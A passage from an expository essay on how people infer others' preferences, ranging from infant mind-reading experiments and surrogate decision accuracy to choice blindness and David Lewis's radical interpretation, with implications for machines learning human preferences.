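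An expectation of efficiency is close to the assumption that the theorem requires, but these experiments don't quite establish that infants make that assumption, because they measure only what infants predict. An infant who thought that the circle hated the larger circle, and that agents always move towards what they hate by the shortest route, would have been surprised by the same jump. Gergely interpreted his results cautiously, proposing with Gergely Csibra that infants at first relate actions, goals and obstacles to each other without attributing any mental states.

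The history of the field also gives reason for caution about small studies of infants. In a well-known experiment, infants preferred a character who helped another climb a hill to one who pushed the climber down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* describes an attempt to repeat it in 37 laboratories with 1,018 infants, of whom 567 provided usable data. Among the infants who saw a helper and a hinderer, 49.34% chose the helper, about what random choice would produce. The other infants saw a comparison scene in which the characters pushed an inanimate object. The experiment concerned liking and not efficiency, so it does not count directly against Gergely or Liu. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds and how to study them*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude from ten years of such projects that some findings about infants replicate well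 and others do not, and that larger samples alone won't overcome the limitations of the methods.

### Other people's tastes

How a child helps someone is better evidence of what she thinks that person wants than where she looks, because to help she has to act on the desire she has inferred. In 1997 Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik tested 159 children aged 14 or 18 months with a bowl of broccoli and a bowl of crackers. An experimenter tasted both, and in the critical condition she looked delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers. Then she held out her hand and asked for some. The 14-month-olds tended to give her whichever food they liked themselves, usually the crackers. The 18-month-olds gave her the food she had seemed to enjoy, even when they did not share her taste.

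The older children correctly linked pleasure with desire, since a child who thought that people grimace at what they like would have handed over the wrong bowl. They are very unlikely to have learned this from lessons about emotion, but by 18 months they had often been pleased and disgusted themselves.

A similar change occurs with knowledge. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes an experiment by MacPherson and Moore in which an adult excitedly asked for one of several toys. One toy was new to the adult but familiar to the child, and another was new to the child. At 13 months, children chose the toy that was new to them, but at 19 months they chose the one that was new to the adult.

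Both results fit simulation, if younger children use their own minds as the model without adjustment and older ones learn to adjust it. They also fit a theory that at first contains only one set of tastes. Lucas and colleagues (2014) gave a theory-based account, using a model that economists apply to consumers. Each person gives weights to an option's features, and the weights add up to the option's utility. People choose with noisy rationality, as in the inverse-planning models. From the choices she sees, the child has to estimate both the weights and how much they vary between people. A child who assumes that tastes hardly vary will treat her own as good evidence of everyone's, until she has met enough people with different tastes. Lucas and colleagues used the model to explain the change between 14 and 18 months as a reasonable response to evidence that doesn't require a new mechanism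 to mature.

The model also explains why the options a person passes over matter. Suppose a puppet takes five toy frogs from a box in which one toy in five is a frog. If it has no preference, the probability of taking five frogs is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. If it likes frogs enough to make each one e² times as likely to be chosen as any other toy, the probability is about 0.115, roughly 360 times higher. If the box holds only frogs, both probabilities are 1 and the choice is no evidence of a preference. Lucas and colleagues found that children's inferences from such samples matched the model. Adults reason similarly. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, a model of this type predicted which of two observed choices people would treat as stronger evidence of a preference, and participants did not expect the person choosing to maximise utility perfectly.

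The child learns here how tastes differ. She already uses the rule that people tend to choose what they like, and the model does not explain how she got it.

### Beliefs that can be false

An observer needs to infer a person's beliefs as well as their desires. If a woman stays outside a café because she wrongly thinks it is closed, a child who could not imagine her mistake would have to conclude that she does not like the café. Whether children can recognise false beliefs before they are four has become one of the most disputed questions in developmental psychology.

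Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reopened the question of when children grasp false beliefs in 2005. In their experiment, 15-month-olds saw a toy move from one box to another while an actor either did or did not know about it. When the actor had not seen the move, infants looked longer if she then reached into the box where the toy really was, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. In 2007 Southgate and colleagues found that, before an actor moved, 25-month-olds looked towards the place where the actor wrongly believed a ball to be. If these results are sound, infants grasp false beliefs long before they can answer a question about Maxi.

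Other researchers offered simpler explanations. Infants might follow a rule that people search for things where they last saw them, without understanding belief. They might react to new combinations of colours, shapes and movements. Or they might have a fast but inflexible system for tracking what others have registered, separate from the slower one that children use from about age four to answer questions.

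Several laboratories then failed to replicate the original results. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 toddlers with the original films, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half looked towards the place where the actor was about to act. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method does not reliably make toddlers predict actions, so it cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. They drew no conclusion about whether infants have a theory of mind. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds on four measures and did not replicate the results from anticipatory looking or from a task based on interaction. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) replicated evidence that two-year-olds respond to another person's ignorance, but found no sign that 18-month-olds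 expect people to act on false beliefs.

However, Hirshkowitz and Rutherford found in *Longer looking to agent with false belief at 7 but not 6 months of age* (2021) that seven-month-olds distinguished an agent with a false belief from one with a true belief, while six-month-olds apparently did not.

The largest test so far comes from ManyBabies, a collaboration of infant laboratories that includes people from both sides of the dispute. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, began by testing whether people distinguish an agent who knows something from one who does not, which is an easier question than false belief. They showed 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults an animated game of hide-and-seek. One character hid near one of two exits from a tunnel, and a second character, who either knew or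 did not know where the first was hiding, entered the tunnel to follow. Viewers who took the chaser's knowledge into account should have looked more at the correct exit when the chaser knew which one it was than when it did not.

In the estimates Zimmer reports, adults directed about 58% of their looking to the right exit when the chaser knew the hiding place and about 38% when it did not. The toddlers' figures were about 56% and 66%, a difference in the opposite direction to the one the researchers had predicted. The toddler data favoured a difference over no difference by about 21 to 1. The evidence from where toddlers looked first was much weaker, at 2.4 to 1.

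No account of early mind-reading predicts that toddlers will expect ignorant people to do better than informed ones. Some feature of the films may have affected where the toddlers looked, or they may have lost interest, since their anticipation declined over the four practice trials while the adults' improved. The experiment does not support the claim that two-year-olds track what others know, but Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the task failed to elicit it. The experiment did not test false beliefs, so *Do infants understand false beliefs* is still fair in treating that question as open.

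The claim that people are born with a complete theory of mind has therefore lost much of its best evidence. The evidence for some early expectation that agents pursue goals efficiently comes from other experiments, which these failures do not affect.

### An empathy module and a prediction module

Armstrong attributes the shared assumptions to evolution. In *Is my result wrong?*, he supposes that each person has an empathy module, E, which takes what someone has done and returns an estimate of what that person wants. A second module, P, uses that estimate to predict what the person will do next. If h_K is what an observer has seen of a person K's behaviour, the prediction is P(E(h_K)).

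Evolution tends to reuse existing mechanisms, so Armstrong expects both modules to be much the same in everyone. This would explain why observers usually agree with each other, and with K herself, about what she wants. The predictions also tend to come true, which is unsurprising because E and P evolved together.

These successes make people confident that they can see each other's desires. But another species could have a reversed empathy module, which returns −R wherever ours returns R, and a prediction module that expects creatures to avoid whatever receives a high score. The two reversals would cancel, so its members would predict each other exactly as well as we do. They would also agree with each other, and each would confirm what the others say about her. Natural selection for good prediction could have produced either species. Agreement and predictive success therefore show that E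 and P work together, but not whether E is right.

Selection might still favour some of these species over others because of what their members do with the estimates. Parents who gave a thirsty child the opposite of what it wanted would leave few descendants. By this argument, which Armstrong does not make, selection would favour our empathy module. But the argument ties E to whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and people want many things that do neither.

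Armstrong offers the modules as a rough interpretation and does not cite experiments that identify them. His sketch fits either theory or simulation, since E could work by applying inborn rules or by running the observer's own planner. He adds that the modules work well only in typical situations and differ somewhat between people and cultures. For example, he cites a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans tended to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. If these differences were deeper, evolution would be a poor explanation of why people agree.

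### Learning to read minds from other people

Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argued in 2014 that people learn to read minds in much the way they learn to read print. In their view, infants have mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about behaviour, but each generation teaches the next to understand beliefs and desires explicitly. Skilled readers agree on how to read a page, even though writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a module for reading it.

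Langley and colleagues report that children whose parents often mention mental states understand minds earlier, as do preschool children with siblings at home. In a study of 1,116 five-year-old twins, environment explained more of the differences in this ability than genes did, although a smaller study of three-year-olds had found some genetic influence. Zimmer adds that training in words for mental states improves children's understanding of knowledge and ignorance before they are three. In her own experiment, 27-month-olds looked more at a box when the speaker pointing to it said he "knew" what was inside than when he said he only "thought" so.

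The twin study supports less than it seems to, because it concerns why some children are ahead of others at five. Why children have the ability at all can have a different explanation. For example, people have legs because of their genes, even though differences between people in their number of legs come mostly from accidents.

Strickland and Jacob object in *Why reading minds is not like reading words* that some societies have lived without writing, but nobody has found one whose healthy adults do not attribute beliefs, intentions and desires to others. Culture does affect the order in which children learn about minds. In verbal tests, children in China and Iran understand that people can lack knowledge before they understand that people can hold different beliefs, while children in Australia and the United States learn these in the reverse order. Strickland and Jacob take this to show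 that cultures emphasise different parts of the same basic ability. Heyes agreed that one such study proves little, and pointed to ethnographic evidence that the Western theory of mind may not be standard everywhere.

Their most serious objection is that the proposal is circular. A pupil can learn from a teacher only if he recognises that she means to tell him something, which already requires him to read her mind. In a comment on their article, the anthropologist Dan Sperber added that nobody has explained how a creature with no way of representing someone else's belief could learn to do so. He compared this to teaching an animal that sees in black and white to see colours. Heyes replied that much social learning happens without anyone intending to teach, so children might learn even from teachers before they understand what teaching is.

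The objection is strong against the claim that children learn all of mind-reading from others. It is weak if they begin with some expectation that agents pursue goals, use it to make sense of the people talking to them, and learn the rest through conversation. This would fit the order in which children start to use words for mental states. They begin to talk about desires at around 18 months and about knowledge some six months later, and they pass Maxi's test about two years after that. A mixed account would also avoid the dilemma in BSPS's *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, which points out that a purely innate ability ought to be more accurate and vary less between cultures than human mind-reading does, while a purely cultural account faces the opposite problem.

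This evidence is compatible with Armstrong's two modules if part of E comes from upbringing. People who grew up together would then agree because they were taught the same things, as with spelling, and people from more distant cultures would agree less. This is consistent with the theorem, because a child who learns from other people gets more information than their behaviour alone. When a father tells his child that the baby is crying because she wants the ball, he gives the child both an example and a label for it. The child can check whether the baby stops crying when she gets the ball, but has to take the father's word that this is what wanting is.

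## How accurate people's judgements of each other are

A father who tells his child that the baby wants the ball may be wrong. To measure how often people misjudge each other, researchers have to compare people's judgements with some standard, and the result depends heavily on which standard they choose.

### Four standards of accuracy

Researchers can check whether a judgement about a person agrees with other observers' judgements, matches her own report, and predicts what she does later. Someone trying to help her needs the judgement to be right about what she wants, which these checks do not guarantee.

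People's judgements of what someone wants can pass all three tests and still be wrong. The woman who eats cake every night, for example, might be weak-willed and prefer fruit. Her friends could all think she loves cake and correctly predict that she will eat it on Friday. She might also tell them she loves it, perhaps because the truth embarrasses her or because she has drawn the same conclusion from years of eating it.

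Agreement with other people is easy to mistake for accuracy. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people look at photographs of the area around someone's eyes and choose which of four words describes what that person is thinking or feeling. The photographs came from magazines, and the test's designers relied on judges to confirm the right answers. A high score therefore shows that someone agrees with most other people, who could be wrong about the person in the photograph.

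### Guessing thoughts from a recording

According to *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, thoughts and feelings are subjective, so the person who has them more or less has to supply the right answers. William Ickes built the standard method for measuring accuracy on this principle in the early 1990s. In the procedure that *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* describes, a camera records two people talking. One of them then watches the recording, pausing from time to time to report what she was thinking or feeling at that point in the conversation. The other person watches the same recording and tries to infer what she reported.

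Judges then compare each inference with the report. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, four judges gave 2 points for essentially the same content, 1 for similar content and 0 for different content. The final score is the percentage of possible points, so someone who scores 20% on ten thoughts may have got two right or come close on four.

Ickes has put typical scores at about 20% for strangers and 30% to 35% for close friends and married couples. The men in the couples study averaged 20% on their partners' thoughts, so even people who know each other well sometimes do no better than typical strangers. But the test is hard, because a passing thought could be about almost anything. A man who can't tell that his wife was thinking about the car may still know that she wants to go home.

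People who are good at recognising expressions are not necessarily good at empathic accuracy tasks. Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, tested 101 people on both and found only a weak relationship. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* points out that the tasks differ because Ickes's method requires an observer to follow thoughts as they change, while many other tests use a still face.

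Motivation also affects accuracy. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* reports that people become less accurate when an accurate reading would threaten their relationship. It also distinguishes how well a judgement follows changes in the other person from whether it is consistently too high or too low. A man whose guesses about his wife's enthusiasm for holidays are always 2 points too high follows every change in it, but still books more holidays than she wants.

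### Imagining and asking

Imagining yourself in another person's place seems an obvious way to understand them. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that tested whether it works. Of 336 people who were given descriptions of some of the tests, 68% expected that doing this would make judgements of others more accurate.

Across 25 experiments, trying to imagine another person's perspective did not make people's judgements of that person more accurate. In the first 15, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes and postures, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. Those who tried to put themselves in the other person's place worked harder and took longer, but did slightly worse than those who received no special instruction. The average effect on accuracy across all 25 experiments was −0.23 standard deviations. Individual results varied,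 so the evidence that imagining doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

In later experiments, people predicted a partner's or a stranger's preferences and opinions. The table shows the average correlation between these predictions and the other person's answers for participants who received no instruction to imagine anything.

| What participants predicted | Romantic partners | Strangers after a short conversation |
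|---|---|---|
| Liking for everyday activities | 0.64 and 0.68 | Not tested |
| Agreement with opinion statements | 0.33 and 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Liking for films | Not tested | 0.40 |
| Liking for works of art | Not tested | 0.35 |
| Liking for jokes | Not tested | 0.16 |

Partners knew each other's habits better than their opinions, probably because they had often seen each other choose activities. Strangers did best on films, but the researchers had picked films aimed at men or at women, so strangers could do fairly well by relying on gender stereotypes.

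The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted on a seven-point scale how much the other would agree with 20 statements. Beforehand, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, while others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

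| Strategy | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half (two groups) | 0.65 and 0.66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Choosing numbers at random would give about 2.9 exact answers. People who asked about everything got nearly twice as many right as people given no instruction, but they were hardly more confident, so confidence is a poor guide to which judgements to trust.

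Asking about half the statements improved predictions only for that half. The questionnaire was designed to keep the statements unrelated, so the result might differ for related preferences. The experiment is also partly circular, because it measured accuracy by what the partner later reported, and asking gets that report early. It shows that asking is the best way to learn what someone will say about her opinions, but not whether what she says is true.

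### Deciding for a patient

When a patient cannot make decisions, doctors often ask a relative, acting as a surrogate, what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by asking patients what they would choose in a hypothetical case, such as a coma after a stroke, and asking the surrogates to predict the patients' answers.

In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, the review found that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law.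 *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a similar median accuracy, 71%, for studies of dementia and other cognitive impairment.

Even these figures can overstate how well surrogates know patients, because most patients may want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. Surrogates predicted correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time.

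A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Patients and surrogates agreed 96% of the time, but given how often each group said yes, they would have agreed 95.1% of the time by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Patients were more divided on whether to join a clinical trial with an adaptive design. Agreement on that question fell to 49%, with a kappa of −0.02, so surrogates did no better than chance.

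The evidence is mixed on whether families do better if they have discussed the subject. Shalowitz and colleagues found no significant benefit from earlier discussions, and *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. However, in one of the dementia studies, from 1994, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In another, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. The experiment with couples suggests a possible explanation. If asking helps only with the matters people ask about, a general conversation about not wanting to suffer may not help a surrogate decide about a ventilator.

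Surrogates also find it hard to set their own wishes aside. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study by Marks and Arkes in which 62.5% of surrogates gave answers that reflected what they wanted for the patient. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not fully exclude their own. Some surrogates may also know what the patient would say and deliberately depart from it because they disagree. In a survey of mostly white, educated American women, 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

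All these studies measure accuracy against what the patient said while well enough to answer. Nobody can find out what a patient in a coma wants, and a person who has never been seriously ill may be wrong about what she would want if she were. A surrogate could therefore match every answer and still be wrong about what the patient wants.

### Errors that observers share

Averaging observers' judgements removes most of their independent mistakes, but not the mistakes that most people make in the same direction. Three of these shared mistakes are especially relevant to inferring preferences.

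The false consensus effect is the tendency to think that others share one's own choices and opinions. In 1977, Ross, Greene and House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused estimated 33%. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known experiments in dozens of laboratories, again found a large effect using two of the original study's scenarios.

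These estimates are more reasonable than they seem because, as Robyn Dawes argued in 1989, a person's own choice is evidence about what others do. Suppose a student starts out thinking that every percentage of students who would agree, from 0 to 100, is equally likely. If she then learns only that she herself would agree, by Bayes' rule she should estimate that two thirds of students would. If she would refuse, she should estimate one third. The students' actual estimates were close to these figures. But Krueger and Clement found in 1994 that people still give their own answer extra weight after they learn how others answered, which is harder to defend.

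False consensus leads observers to infer preferences closer to their own. This can make them more accurate when the two people are alike. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming complete agreement. False consensus most harms people with unusual tastes, whose preferences observers are least likely to guess in any other way.

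Another error is to attribute behaviour to a person's character or attitudes when circumstances explain it. Jones and Harris (1967) had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (for). When the writers had chosen their side, the average estimates were 59.6 for the favourable essay and 17.4 for the critical one. When someone else had assigned the side, they were still 44.1 and 22.9, so half of the difference between the two essays remained. A particularly enthusiastic essay might reveal something about the writer's attitude, but the assigned side alone should not.

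An observer who makes this error mistakes a constraint for a preference. If a woman takes the bus because she can't afford a car, the observer would conclude that she likes buses, and a helper that drew the same conclusion would buy her a season ticket.

The third error is the curse of knowledge, in which people assume that others know what they know. Eyal and colleagues tested this with a task based on one by Birch and Bloom. In the story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister then moves it to a red one and rearranges the containers. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each of the four containers. Across four experiments, the average estimate for the red container among participants without special instructions was between 21% and 39%, although Vicki did not know the violin was there. Putting themselves in her place reduced participants'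 estimates somewhat. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt repeated Birch and Bloom's experiment with many more people and concluded in 2014 that the effect was much smaller than originally reported.

Even a small error about what someone believes can lead to an error about what they want. In the example of the two cafés, an observer who knows that the near one is open may assume that the woman knows too. If she goes to the far one because she thinks the near one is closed, he will wrongly conclude that she prefers the far one.

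### The same conduct explained in two countries

The tendency to explain behaviour by character is stronger in some places than in others. In a 1984 study that Armstrong cites, Joan Miller asked people in Chicago and in Mysore, in southern India, to describe and explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. Young children in the two cities gave similar explanations, but the differences grew with age, as one would expect if the differences were learned.

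In one case, a lawyer had a motorcycle accident on his way to court, and his passenger hit his head. The lawyer took the passenger to hospital and went on to court, and the passenger later died. Americans tended to explain the lawyer's behaviour by his character, for instance calling him irresponsible, while Indians tended to mention his duty to be in court. Only the first explanation implies that he cared little about his passenger.

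Later research has made the contrast less sharp. Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan concluded in a 1999 review that East Asians also explain behaviour by character, but take more account of circumstances when these are noticeable. In an experiment by Choi and Nisbett, Koreans who first had to write an essay defending an assigned position inferred less about other people's views from their assigned essays, while Americans hardly changed their judgements. This suggests that cultures differ more in how readily people correct for circumstances than in whether they have a concept of character.

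When essays are assigned, the experimenter knows that the writer had no choice and can tell which observers are mistaken. Nobody controlled the lawyer's reasons in this way, so even if all the observers in Chicago or in Mysore agreed, they could still be wrong about what he wanted.

### What people know about their own choices

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson questioned whether people know the reasons for their own choices better than observers do. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair nearly four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices as an outsider would, by citing a plausible reason.

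In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of 354 switches at once, and no more than 26% by any measure. Many explained the choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as those given for real choices. When the researchers described the trick, the vast majority of participants were confident that they would have noticed it, according to *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014).

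The researchers called this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), a reply to critics, presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. People had cited that work constantly, but it had produced no research programme.

But someone who says nothing about a switch may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this by replacing the card trick with a computer and measuring participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and saw the wrong one eight times. They reported 56% of the switches immediately, and the total rose to 92% after the researchers revealed the trick and asked which trials it had affected. Their pupils also widened at switches they had not mentioned at the time.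 Of the ten people who had said nothing during the experiment, nine explained that they thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

The reply is convincing for photographs but less so for faces. In the second experiment, 23 people chose between faces shown in black and white. They reported 60% of switches at once and identified only 29% of the rest later, which brought the total to 72%. Some choice blindness seems to be real, particularly when the options look alike and little depends on the choice. Missing a switch doesn't mean that someone had no preference. In *choice blindness in financial decision making*, 62% of the responses from people who missed a switch still fitted their first preference, while 20% implied a significant change.

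More recent evidence suggests that people often know quite well how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and calculated how well they correlated with each participant's reported weights. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, earlier studies had typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

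About half the participants in the studies of homes used only one feature, which is easy to report. The averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these participants. The researchers also showed each participant's choices to other people and paid them for accuracy. These observers were less accurate than the participants themselves, which suggests that the participants were not just working out their reasons from their own behaviour.

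Morris and colleagues and Nisbett and Wilson partly describe different things. People may know that they care about a kitchen without knowing that the order of the options influenced them. The newer result, from Morris and colleagues, also doesn't show that people know what they want. A weak-willed woman who says that sweetness decides what she eats at night is describing her choices correctly, but she may wish that it didn't. To estimate the weights, Morris and colleagues also had to make a reasonable assumption about the planner, that people chose either by combining all the features or by using one or more of three common shortcuts.

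### Human judgement as a teacher for machines

A machine could learn to infer preferences from examples of people judging what someone else wants. How well this works would depend on the kind of preference. People's judgements are good examples to learn from when they concern wants that nearly everyone shares, in familiar situations. Observers can then rely on what people generally want, as surrogates could with the clot-dissolving drug, and the machine could learn this too without knowing much about any individual.

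A person's own answers are much better evidence of her individual tastes and opinions than an observer's guesses. Collecting more guesses helps most when observers are fairly accurate and make independent mistakes. If 25 surrogates were each right 68% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. But a patient does not have 25 relatives who each know something different about her, and strangers' predictions of opinions barely correlated with the truth. Strangers would also share errors, such as mistaking constraints for tastes, which voting would reinforce. Showing strangers what options the person had and what she knew would probably help more than adding voters.

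A person's own answers are most useful when they are about a specific choice that she understands and has little reason to misrepresent. They are less useful when they are about the causes of her behaviour, conditions she has never experienced, or conflicting desires.

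## Would complete knowledge of a brain settle what its owner wants?

Observers misjudge what people want, and people sometimes misjudge it themselves, so one might look for the answer in the brain instead. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility in an appendix about a game of poker.

Alice and Bob are playing Texas Hold'em, in which players combine their own two cards with five shared cards. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob might hold, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call his bet or fold, and she calls.

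She may call to win money, because she relies on the odds and ignores Bob's manner. Or she may want Bob and call to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, because she trusts his confidence and expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

Her algorithm could show which motive she has. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

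These programs act differently in other poker hands, so someone could also tell them apart by watching Alice for longer. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that people would normally learn her motive from how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she confesses to her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But he argues that people also rely on assumptions about humans to interpret this evidence, since an Alice who wants Bob could in theory act in every situation exactly as one who wants money would.

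An investigator can read Alice's motive from her program only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose someone renames the estimate in the program that uses the cards "chance of losing". Every step stays the same, but Alice now seems to call when she expects to lose, so she seems to want Bob to win. The number is high when she has strong cards, so if it represents her chance of losing, she is very wrong about poker. That is a good reason to reject the new name, but it assumes that people's beliefs are mostly true. Philosophers were discussing such assumptions long before anyone applied them to machine learning.

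### Every physical fact about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but doesn't yet know what Karl believes, wants or means by his words. The physical facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, and his whole physical history. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not proposing a practical way to find out what Karl thinks. He assumed that they do determine them, so two physically identical men could not want different things.

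He answers that the physical facts determine Karl's desires through the principles of common-sense psychology, and he lists six. Four mainly connect Karl's attitudes with his language, for example by requiring that what he says normally reveals what he believes. The other two apply directly to preferences. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, he should believe and desire what the interpreter thinks he ought to.

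Lewis quotes Donald Davidson's version of charity, in which the interpreter tries to find the speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson considered how to understand a speaker's language without detailed information about his beliefs and intentions. What a person says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean, so the interpreter has to work out both together, just as an observer of behaviour has to work out a planner and a reward function together. Assuming the speaker is mostly right gives the interpreter somewhere to start. Lewis thought this approach relied too much on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, treating speech like any other behaviour, and to interpret the language afterwards.

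Lewis suggests that Karl and his interpreter should share, approximately, a way of learning from evidence and a set of basic values. Their beliefs and desires can then differ because their lives have differed, whereas a cruder principle of charity would give Karl the interpreter's own desires. The basic values need to match only roughly, since Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

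Rationalization and Charity together rule out the accounts that simplicity could not. If Karl had no preferences, he would have no reason for anything he does. If he always pursued the opposite of what he wants, his desires would be reasons against his behaviour. Both accounts violate Rationalization. If he wanted to do everything he does, even when he misses a train, he would be perfectly rational but would have many desires that nobody with our basic values would share, which violates Charity.

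Armstrong would call both principles normative assumptions. For Lewis, however, they help to define what beliefs and desires are, and nothing counts as Karl's desires unless it more or less fits them. On this view, someone who claims that Karl wants the opposite of whatever he pursues is using the word "desire" for something else, rather than offering a rival theory of Karl's desires. This is a good reply to a sceptic but less useful to the designer of a machine, because a machine that had every physical fact about Karl would still need information about which principles to apply.

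The principles can also conflict. By Rationalization, the woman who eats cake every night seems to want cake, but an interpreter who values health may conclude by Charity that she wants to be healthy and lacks willpower. Lewis accepts that when no interpretation fits every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and his possible example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He denies only that two conflicting interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo, fairly, because no proof could count against it. But a helper most needs an answer in the conflicts that he does accept.

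Lewis later decided that he was wrong to consider Karl alone. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he gives the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain physical state means that a particular number is in register 17. In a defective 58C, this state may have different causes and effects, but Lewis thinks it still means the same thing, because that is what it means in 58Cs generally. Similarly, one of Karl's brain states may be a desire for fame because of the role it plays in most people, even if it plays a different role in him.

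If this is right, complete knowledge of a single brain would not be enough, because an investigator would also have to know how other brains work and decide which ones to include. Lewis acknowledges that it may be unclear which group counts as Karl's kind, and that human brains may differ far more than calculators do. Where the answer depends on which group is chosen, he considers Karl's desires indeterminate.

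### Sentences, patterns or nothing at all

Lewis's principles do not specify what a desire would look like in a brain. Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of belief that apply equally well to desire. Realists compare having a belief to having a virus, an internal matter of fact that observers can often guess correctly. Interpretationists compare it to having style or talent.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) arranges several philosophers by how literally they think beliefs exist. Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett opposes, is the most literal. As Dennett describes Fodor's view, beliefs and desires are formulae written in the brain in an inner language of thought, and everyday psychology works because observers dimly detect these formulae despite slips, distractions and their own mistakes. If Fodor is right, an investigator could find a preference in a brain much as she might find a sentence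 in a book, but she would have to learn the language first. She would also have to tell whether a formula about rain is a belief or a desire, which is the choice of labels that Armstrong's diagram did not settle.

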